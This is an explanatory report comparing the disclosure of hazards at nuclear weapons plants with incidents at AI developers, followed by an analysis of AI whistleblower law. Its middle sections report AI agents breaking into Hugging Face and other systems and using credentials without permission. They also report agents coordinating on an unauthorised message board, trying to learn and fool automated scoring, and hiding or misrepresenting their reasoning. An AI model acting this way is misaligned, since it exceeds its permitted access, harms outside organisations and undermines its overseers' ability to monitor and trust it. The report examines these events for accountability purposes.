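The Green Run accounted for only about 1.1 per cent of the radioactive iodine that Hanford released between 1944 and 1949, according to an estimate cited by GAO, but it shocked people more than the routine releases did. In 1945 routine operations released more than 45,000 curies a month, almost six times as much as the entire Green Run. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments judged that the Green Run's effects on public health were "quite limited". People who wanted to know whether Hanford had endangered them had more reason to worry about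 the routine releases.

The health effects of the Hanford releases are disputed. According to the Arms Control Association, the government's dose study estimated that Hanford had exposed up to two million people to potentially harmful amounts of radiation. The final report of the disputed thyroid study, which found no link to the releases, was not published until 2002, 16 years after the files became public. The study cannot rule out harm to individuals, but many people may have spent those years more afraid than they needed to be.

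Hanford's workers complained about the press coverage at the time. According to the Los Angeles Times, Michael Fox, a Rockwell engineer, told a scientific committee in 1986 that coal killed 20,000 people a year without attracting such bad press. He was right that people should compare risks. But coal miners know that their work is dangerous, whereas officials had hidden the risk from Hanford's neighbours, so they could not make the comparison.

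Secrecy can make exaggerated fears harder to correct. People who learned that the government had deliberately released radiation over their towns had reason to wonder whether it had been experimenting on them. GAO read the still-classified passages of the Green Run report and found nothing to suggest that the test was meant to study radiation's effects on people. Residents could not read those passages, so they had to take GAO's word for it.

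## How hazards at AI developers have come to light

Between 2024 and 2026, hazards at frontier AI developers became public through many of the same channels as nuclear hazards, but usually much faster. In the best-documented case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents are models that can carry out long tasks on their own. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. When a hazard stays inside a company, there is no outside victim to report it, so the public still depends mostly on employees and on evaluators whom the company lets in.

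### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Unlike an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, it covered opinions as well as secrets. Employees who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signatories to say that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had signed it or because they had no criticism to make.

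Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign the agreement, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Vox reported on the agreements in May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known it could. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. Casey Ruud's settlement with Westinghouse had contained a similar ban on discussing safety, which DOE had removed, whereas OpenAI relented only after Kokotajlo refused to sign and Vox reported on the agreements.

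On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". The Hungarian news article *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (Portfolio, 2026) summarises their argument that companies have financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, while confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation keep workers quiet. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed.

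The letter described no particular hazard, but that August Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told California policymakers that GPT-4, then OpenAI's main model, had gone into use in India in breach of internal safety procedures. In September Saunders told a Senate hearing that the company had repeatedly put quick releases ahead of thorough testing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

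Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The company did not know whose system it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reconstructs what OpenAI knew at the time. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert. The next day staff found evidence that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack, and the company said so publicly on 21 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind the attack* cites a Wall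 Street Journal report that Hugging Face also learned of the agents' role only about ten days after the intrusion.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was accurate about the alert, which nevertheless came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that OpenAI might not have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis.

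OpenAI therefore does not seem to have hidden the attack during that week, because its managers did not know about it. At the weapons plants, this kind of ignorance was the hardest to prove. But OpenAI's managers did have some warning. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report, the company later said that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in its research environment in May, more than two months earlier. OpenAI also conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

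Hugging Face could announce the attack quickly because it had its own logs of more than 17,000 events. The farmers across the river from Hanford had no measurements of the iodine in their milk, so they had to wait for the government's.

### What outside evaluators added

OpenAI's early account gave few details. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the victim's detailed report of 29 July with a short list of points from OpenAI. OpenAI then asked two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved. Their staff worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

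Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. They had read about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously assumed one or two agents were involved in the attack.

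METR and Redwood also corrected OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke in to get the answers to a test, but the evaluators found that the agents could already produce answers, and that most were trying to learn how the automated scoring worked in order to fool it. Without knowing this, OpenAI would have had trouble fixing the right problem.

But OpenAI let the evaluators examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the company's slow response afterwards. OpenAI's own report covered those periods but omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents. This arrangement was still better than the one in 1986, when DOE investigated Rockwell's plutonium plants itself and let the company read and correct the report.

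Evaluators can also warn of a hazard before it does any harm. By the time OpenAI admitted responsibility, the UK government's AI Security Institute had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were getting better at long, complex cyber operations. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face. The finding was about what such models could do, so nobody could have learned from it that one was already carrying out an attack.

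### Other incidents

On 30 July Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The tests dated back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also admitted in the weeks after the July attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Both companies disclosed the incidents voluntarily, but Hugging Face's announcement had probably given them a reason to search their records.

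OpenAI was slower to give a full account. On 28 July it said it had found a small number of other cases in which its models had used exposed login details, none as severe as the Hugging Face attack. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) lists several incidents that emerged later, involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. OpenAI had kept quiet about the wiki incident for weeks, until outside investigators found it and Reuters reported it. Koch and his two co-authors support AI whistleblowers and oppose self-regulation, but Altman partly accepted the criticism, saying the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

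In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September, so for most of those three months nobody at the company knew. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long to inform the Government". According to Koch, OpenAI refused to tell members of the US Congress about other incidents when they asked. Like Patsy Mink in 1971, they would have needed a committee's backing to compel an answer.

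In September OpenAI set up a formal process to investigate and publicly report unexpected behaviour by its models, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). This may increase the number of reports even if the models behave no worse.

### Resignations and anonymous warnings

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He had worked on training AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build systems that improve themselves. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that his post drew more than 125 million views. He told Axios that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners" (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*).

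But Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was giving an informed opinion about the future, whereas Ruud had documented problems at particular plants, which DOE could check one by one. Coxon's warning was harder to dismiss because a senior colleague agreed with it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan.

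Safety researchers had also resigned publicly from OpenAI and Anthropic in February (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Coxon resigned at a time when he was more likely to get attention. He called METR's report, published two weeks earlier, a shock, and within days the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed slowing the pace of development. It is difficult to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of powerful people agreeing with it. The same is true of the plutonium injections, which became national news only when a cabinet secretary spoke about them.

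Other employees have stayed anonymous. On 24 November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic considered some models too dangerous to release. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* summarises the claims that some models hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations during tests, and that staff at times could not keep them under control.

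Axios had so many sources that it probably wasn't relying on one disgruntled employee. But Portfolio notes that the report contained no measurements that would let outsiders judge whether control was getting harder. Neither company confirmed the details in its response. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had already delayed training a recent model to strengthen safety. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public should hear from the employees directly, which would at least let legislators ask for the test results.

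### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of the dispute.

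On 1 September, the technology news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher who had helped METR read the agents' transcripts, and they asked to see the three employees' messages to him. Some of the three had used disappearing messages on the encrypted app Signal. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters, and the three deny sharing any outside the company.

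Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces OpenAI's statement that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. The statement also refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers have described, but does not specify it. Korbak says his managers told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

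Nobody outside the company can settle this on the published evidence. A developer is entitled to dismiss people who leak its designs, and disappearing messages make an innocent explanation harder to prove. But OpenAI has not shown that any of the three leaked anything. The case resembles one from April 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems, and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon, which reported the firings in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, could not establish what the information was.

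The dismissals may discourage others whatever the reason for them. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. He has an interest in saying so, but the NRC tracks even unproven claims of retaliation at nuclear plants because they can have this effect.

The dispute also involves a trade secret that is hard to separate from a hazard. A model's design determines whether people can read its reasoning, and is also what competitors most want to know. Anthropic's agreement to give METR "employee-like access" excludes model designs for that reason. Hanford's release figures posed a similar problem, but officials could have warned the neighbours without revealing the plant's output. A developer could likewise tell evaluators how much of a model's reasoning is readable without explaining how the model works.

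### How the lags compare

The table covers the cases with dates good enough to estimate a lag. The first case comes from a November 2026 Reuters report, which Portfolio summarises.

| Hazard | Who made it public | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|
| Weak internal security at OpenAI before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 | Reuters | About 4 years |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's role |
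| Break-ins by Anthropic's models, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Up to 4 months |
| Access to the Australian health portal, June 2026 | OpenAI told the government; press reports followed | About 3 months |

Most of these lags are far shorter than the 36 years for the Green Run. They are closer to the lags for then-current hazards at the weapons plants, such as the failed restart at Savannah River in 1988, which a reporter knew about within nine days. Part of the difference from the older nuclear cases is unavoidable, because ChatGPT is only about four years old and the table omits any incident that a company is still hiding.

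Nobody can count those missing incidents. Most known incidents are break-ins at other organisations, which can leave traces in the victim's logs. The one hazard in the table that stayed inside a company took the longest to become public. OpenAI's employees told their managers about the security problems before ChatGPT's release, much as Ruud first reported his findings to Rockwell, but the public did not hear about the warnings for about four years. One case cannot establish a pattern, but the delay is what one would expect if hazards that stay inside a company depend on employees to become public.

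### What could replace records requests

FOIA would have been little use in most of these cases because, unlike Hanford's monitoring reports, a developer's test logs and emails belong to a private company. Requesters can ask only for what federal agencies hold, such as contracts, letters, and the agencies' own records of OpenAI's agents probing their websites.

Even those records may be exempt from disclosure. If a company voluntarily tells an agency about a dangerous model and receives an assurance of confidentiality, it can probably rely on the exemption for business information, which the Supreme Court widened in 2019. Files from a criminal investigation have a separate exemption. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state but exempts the reports from the state's public records act. The state is to publish anonymised summaries instead, starting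 in 2027.

Public incident reports would fill part of the gap. A legal deadline that started when a company discovered an incident could have shortened the delay over the Australian portal. It would not have helped during the week when OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, so a reporting rule also needs to require monitoring. Wiblin, who campaigns for more pressure on AI companies, says in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic would stop states from requiring incident reports, published safety plans or independent evaluations. There is a reasonable case for one national rule instead of many state ones, but only if it requires at least as much disclosure.

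Auditors can examine the raw evidence, as METR and Redwood did, but the company controls their access. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings from a later pilot, in which METR researchers worked inside the company. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, signed a White House accord that commits them to working with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary. At nuclear weapons plants, DOE could not choose which weeks GAO's auditors examined, although GAO, like the AI auditors, had no power to shut down what it audited.

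Companies also publish their own assessments when they release a model. According to Koch, OpenAI acknowledged in its paper on Astra that the model was harder to monitor, so anyone could learn of that hazard without a leak. Companies choose what to include, but employees and evaluators can check and contradict specific public claims.

With all three substitutes, the company or its chosen auditor decides which questions to ask. A FOIA requester, by contrast, can follow a footnote to a document that officials would rather not discuss, as happened with the Green Run. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a regulator that could demand a developer's records and had to release everything except genuine trade secrets and security risks.

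Even such a regulator could demand only records that exist. METR and Redwood could explain the July attack because the agents had written down their reasoning and OpenAI had kept it. Some developers have discussed models that reason for longer while writing down less. Balesni and Greenblatt wanted companies to agree not to build such models. If companies build them anyway, later investigators could find evidence missing, as at Hanford, where scientists had avoided taking some samples.

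## Legal protection for people who report hazards at AI developers

The United States had no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, and Congress still had not passed one by early December. Section 211 has protected nuclear workers since 1978, but AI researchers depend mostly on state law. California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, mainly protects employees who report that a company has broken the law, and many of the hazards that worry AI researchers do not involve illegal conduct.

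### California's two laws

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important existing protection for employees of frontier developers. The section protects employees of any company in the state who report a suspected violation of federal, state or local law. They can report to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Employers may not adopt policies that stop employees from making these reports.

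The burden of proof is the same as under Section 211, but since 2024 California has also presumed retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise. The presumption would not have covered Anna Keller, the hypothetical weld inspector, because she lost her job 93 days after her email.

The second law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It protects employees who report that a developer has broken SB 53 itself. It also protects reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public, but only if the danger comes from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm also has to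 come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

This threshold is much higher than in other whistleblower laws. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that federal employees have long had protection for reporting a "substantial and specific" danger, and that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. Illinois and New York use similar wording in laws that cover ordinary employees.

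Critics of SB 53 say that late amendments removed protection from many of the people most likely to notice a hazard. The version that LawAI analysed would have covered contractors as well as employees. The final law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and happens to discover a danger has to rely on section 1102.5. But the amendments also widened the law by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

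SB 53 also requires the largest developers to let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company. The company must update an employee who reports a concern every month on what it is doing about the report, and must tell its directors and officers about such reports at least every quarter. Bad news at the weapons plants often did not reach headquarters, so this requirement could be valuable even if no case reaches a court.

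### Protection in the European Union

A 2019 EU directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since 2 August 2026, these laws have included the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive covers employees, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and suppliers' staff. Authorities must keep the reporting person's identity confidential. If the authorities don't take suitable action within a set period, usually three months, a person who has reported to them can go public. Someone who reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger can go public immediately.

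Like Section 211, the directive protects people who report breaches rather than dangers. This limit matters less in Europe than in California, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards could itself be a breach. Nuclear workers benefit in the same way from the NRC's many rules. But each EU country applies the directive through its own law, and a researcher employed in California would probably struggle to use any of these laws against an American employer.

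### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees, and independent contractors, who report any of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology
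- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security

The second category would have covered the OpenAI employees who warned their managers about weak internal security before ChatGPT's release. The third would protect someone who reports a hazard when no law has been broken.

Workers could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. They could also report to a supervisor, or to someone else at the company with the power to deal with the problem. They would need only a reasonable belief that they were reporting one of the three things. A worker who won a retaliation case would get the job back, twice the back pay owed, with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

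No contract, including a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), could waive these rights. An employer could not require a worker to go through arbitration before seeking help from the Labor Department or a court. Because arbitration is usually private, this ban would also make it harder to keep the hazard secret.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to remove the words about failing to respond appropriately, which they say appear in no other federal whistleblower law. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both the danger and the company's inadequate response, and that a company could cite any token measure in its defence. They are right that the phrase is open to dispute, but they overstate the burden, because a worker would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate.

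The bill's deadlines are another weakness. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for filing a claim, but the bill applies that limit only to lawsuits. A worker must first complain to the Labor Department, under a procedure the bill borrows from an aviation law with a 90-day deadline. A court could therefore hold that an AI researcher has only 90 days to complain, half as long as a nuclear worker has.

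### Where the federal bills stand

Grassley's bill went to the Senate's health, education and labor committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a matching bill in the House.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But the Senate failed to take up its version of the bill, by a vote of 50 to 46, according to POGO, a watchdog group. The amendment therefore could not get a Senate floor vote that summer. The House had passed its own version in July, and negotiators from the two chambers can still add provisions to the final text.

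In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block. The bill did not pass, and Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November. At the start of December Congress was still arguing over what to include in the final defence bill. If the defence bill leaves out the whistleblower protections and Grassley's bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again.

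The House has its own AI package, which began in June as a 269-page draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Sayidali and colleagues say the draft contained whistleblower protections, but it is unclear whether these survived when Obernolte and Trahan split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

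One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would set safety rules for the most capable models. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan instead began rewriting the act and may go ahead without him. The Democrats won both chambers in November, so her version has a better chance of passing than his.

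The rewrite could affect whistleblowers even if it doesn't mention them. According to Trahan's office, the original package would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Employees in California would then have fewer state rules whose violations they could report under section 1102.5, although they could report violations of the new federal rules. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict.

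### Comparison with Section 211

| | Section 211 | California section 1102.5 | California SB 53 | EU directive, for the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees of nuclear licensees and their contractors, the NRC, DOE and most DOE contractors | Employees of any company in the state | Frontier developers' employees who deal with serious safety risks | Employees, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and suppliers' staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
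| Protected reports | Violations of nuclear law | Violations of any law | Breaches of SB 53; dangers from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses |
| Recipients | Employer, Congress, official proceedings | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, safety colleagues who can investigate | Employer and authorities; the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues who can act |
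| Burden of proof | Worker shows the report contributed; employer needs clear and convincing evidence | Same, plus a presumption of retaliation for 90 days | Same as Section 211 | Worker shows a report and harm; employer must prove another reason | Same as Section 211 |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, back pay, compensation, legal costs | Lost pay, damages, legal costs, penalty of up to $10,000 | Court orders against retaliation, legal costs | Vary by country, but must include full compensation | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation, legal costs |

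The federal bill would protect more kinds of reports than Section 211 and entitle workers who win their cases to more money. It would also let workers sue after 180 days without a decision, instead of a year, and guarantee them a jury trial. But unlike Section 211 and section 1102.5, the bill does not mention protection for workers who refuse to break the law.

Even when the burden of proof favours the employee, an employer's motive is hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt California's 90-day presumption, which would make companies justify dismissals that come soon after a report. But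 an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could then report a concern to gain protection.

### A dangerous but lawful release

Helen Marsh, a hypothetical researcher, tests models for a large frontier developer in San Francisco. She finds that a new model can help an unskilled user plan cyberattacks on hospitals, and she estimates that an attack could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The developer adds safeguards that she can get around in an afternoon. It publishes her results accurately, follows its own safety framework and releases the model. On 9 March Marsh emails her manager to object, and a week later she tells an official at the Commerce Department. The developer fires her on 20 April.

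Section 1102.5 does not protect Marsh, because she has no reason to believe that the developer broke any law. The 90-day presumption does not help her either, because it applies only to protected reports. If the developer had departed from its published safety framework, she would have had a violation to report, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

SB 53 covers Marsh because she works on safety, but it probably does not cover her warning. The damage she expects is far below the law's $1 billion threshold. Even if she thought an attack could kill more than 50 patients, the law probably still would not cover her warning. It counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, and in this case a human attacker would be directing the model.

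Marsh would have a good claim under the federal bill because the danger is specific, she reported it to people listed in the bill, and she has evidence that the safeguards do not work. The developer would reply that it had responded to the danger and fired her for another reason. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) uses a similar case to argue for the bill, but the company in that case also misrepresents its test results. Marsh's developer has been honest, so her case is a stricter test of the bill.

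The value of the remedy depends on Marsh's pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If Marsh earns the median and half of it is equity, she would lose about $278,000 in cash in a year without work. Double back pay for that year would be about $557,000, or $1.1 million if the court counted the equity too.

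Winning would not take the model off the market. The official Marsh told has no general power to withdraw a lawful product. If Marsh went to a newspaper instead, neither the California laws nor the federal bill would protect her.

### What carries over from the nuclear cases

Congress took until 1992 to protect nuclear workers who reported hazards only to their employers. California's section 1102.5, which also covers workers at AI developers, has protected internal reports since 2014, and SB 53 and the federal bill included them from the start.

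The laws treat contractors less consistently. The main nuclear law did not protect DOE's contractors at the weapons plants until 1992. Gitau and colleagues describe the same mistake in finance. A 2002 law protected employees of public companies who reported fraud, but by 2010 the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. SB 53 does not cover contractors. The federal bill covers independent contractors, but it is unclear whether it covers the staff of outside organisations that test a developer's models.

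The bill also lacks the EU directive's requirement that agencies keep a whistleblower's name secret. Kei Sugaoka's experience shows why one is needed, since the Japanese regulator gave his name to the company he had reported. Confidentiality may be harder to achieve at an AI developer, because if only four people saw a test result, a report about it can identify the whistleblower even if the agency withholds the name.

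A report also needs a recipient who can act on it. The NRC can order repairs or a shutdown at a commercial reactor, but no federal agency licenses frontier models. The U.S. Senate bill refers to "the appropriate regulatory official" without identifying one. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would fill part of this gap. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Even this power might not have stopped the release in Marsh's case, because she estimated damage well short of a catastrophe.

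LawAI recommends a designated office or hotline to receive reports, run by people experienced in handling sensitive information, and suggests the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. A single office would be easier to secure and easier for researchers to find. But the Commerce Department also promotes American business, so it would have a milder version of the conflict that the AEC had when it both made weapons and oversaw their safety. Protecting reports to Congress as well would give workers somewhere else to go if the office ignored them.

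Other pressures on AI researchers have no close equivalent in the nuclear cases. The NRC can police its licensees' employment agreements, but no agency routinely does this at AI developers. Researchers may hold much of their wealth in shares they can sell only when the company allows it. Many are in the country on visas that depend on their employer, so they could lose their right to stay if they are dismissed. Gitau and colleagues propose temporary permission to stay and work while a claim is pending.

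### Equity, outside testers and silencing agreements

OpenAI's exit agreements put nearly $2 million of Daniel Kokotajlo's shares at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The federal bill bans discrimination in the terms of employment "or post-employment", which a court might apply to a company that took back shares. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to state explicitly that the ban covers this. The case for doing so is strong, because one added sentence would settle the question, and employees would not have to risk their savings to find out how a court would rule.

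Compensating an employee for shares she has not yet earned is more complicated. Gitau and colleagues want double back pay to include equity. Double cash pay would roughly make up for Marsh's lost equity over one year, but not if she lost several years' worth of shares at once. But nobody knows what a private company's shares will be worth, so doubling an estimate of their value could give her a windfall or very little. A court could avoid much of this problem by ordering the company to give her the shares themselves on the original schedule.

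Gitau and colleagues propose protecting any outside tester to whom a developer gives access under a written agreement. This would help researchers at groups such as METR, whose employers may not want to punish them but who depend on the developer for access. Because access is the main thing they could lose, a court would need the power to restore it. Judges may be reluctant to make a company give an outsider access to its systems, especially if the company says the tester broke its security rules. Compensation or a public finding of retaliation might be more realistic.

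The proposal would still leave a gap in protection for the developer's employees. The bill protects employees who report hazards to the government or to people within their company, but METR is neither. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, says his job was to talk to METR. If he had told its staff about a danger, the bill would not clearly have protected him.

The third proposal concerns agreements that frighten people into silence even though no court would enforce them. The bill would help an employee who had already spoken, but not one who read an NDA and decided to keep quiet. According to Sayidali and colleagues, GAO found in March 2026 that broad NDAs discourage people from speaking. They want Congress to copy a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Under the rule, imposing an agreement that impedes reports to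 the SEC is a violation in itself. The SEC brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty.

A federal ban on agreements that stop employees from reporting hazards to the government would require little of honest companies, which could keep their NDAs and add a clause allowing such reports. But the SEC's similar rule works because the SEC looks for violations. California's ban on policies that prevent employees from reporting violations was already in force when OpenAI was using its exit agreements. A federal ban would probably achieve little unless an agency had the staff to read contracts and the power to fine companies.

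Gitau and colleagues also propose fining companies up to 1 per cent of their worldwide revenue for retaliation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. A fine that large would matter to a developer, unlike one researcher's back pay. Their proposal for prison sentences is harder to justify. A manager who deliberately retaliated could face up to five years in prison if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger, as workers would in many of the cases the bill is meant to cover.

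### Secrets, mistakes and lawsuits

Developers have good reason to worry about trade secrets. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's designs by hiring one of its employees. The federal bill reduces this risk by protecting only reports made to the government or within the company.

But the bill may also leave honest whistleblowers open to lawsuits over trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law. Marsh suspects no violation, so that immunity would not cover her. The bill would forbid her employer to fire her for a "lawful" report, but the company could argue that revealing its secrets made the report unlawful. Congress could close this gap by extending the 2016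 immunity to confidential reports of danger.

Security is a stronger objection to protecting public disclosures. If Marsh published her method of getting round the safeguards, she could help someone attack a hospital. Gitau and colleagues would protect people who go public when the danger is imminent or when other channels have failed or would be futile. Their exclusion for classified information would not stop Marsh from publishing her method, because a private company's test results are usually not classified. A better rule would protect her for warning the public about the danger, but not for releasing details that would help an attacker.

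The law for federal employees already protects some disclosures to the press, so their claim that protecting direct disclosures to the public would be unprecedented in the United States is not quite right. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut protection on flights. At Hanford, DOE closed the two plutonium plants only after the Seattle Times wrote about them. A law that never protects public warnings works only if at least one official recipient listens.

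Whistleblowers will also make mistakes. The reasonable-belief standard rightly protects honest ones, because even a partly mistaken report can be useful. Jim Stone correctly predicted that the blocks of waste at Rocky Flats would fail, though he was wrong about the cause. An official who receives a mistaken report in confidence can check it before anyone else hears of it. The bill also has some safeguard against vague alarms. Bullock and Arnold expect that it would not cover fears about highly speculative future harms, so Jacob Coxon's general warning about the race to build more powerful AI would probably not qualify.

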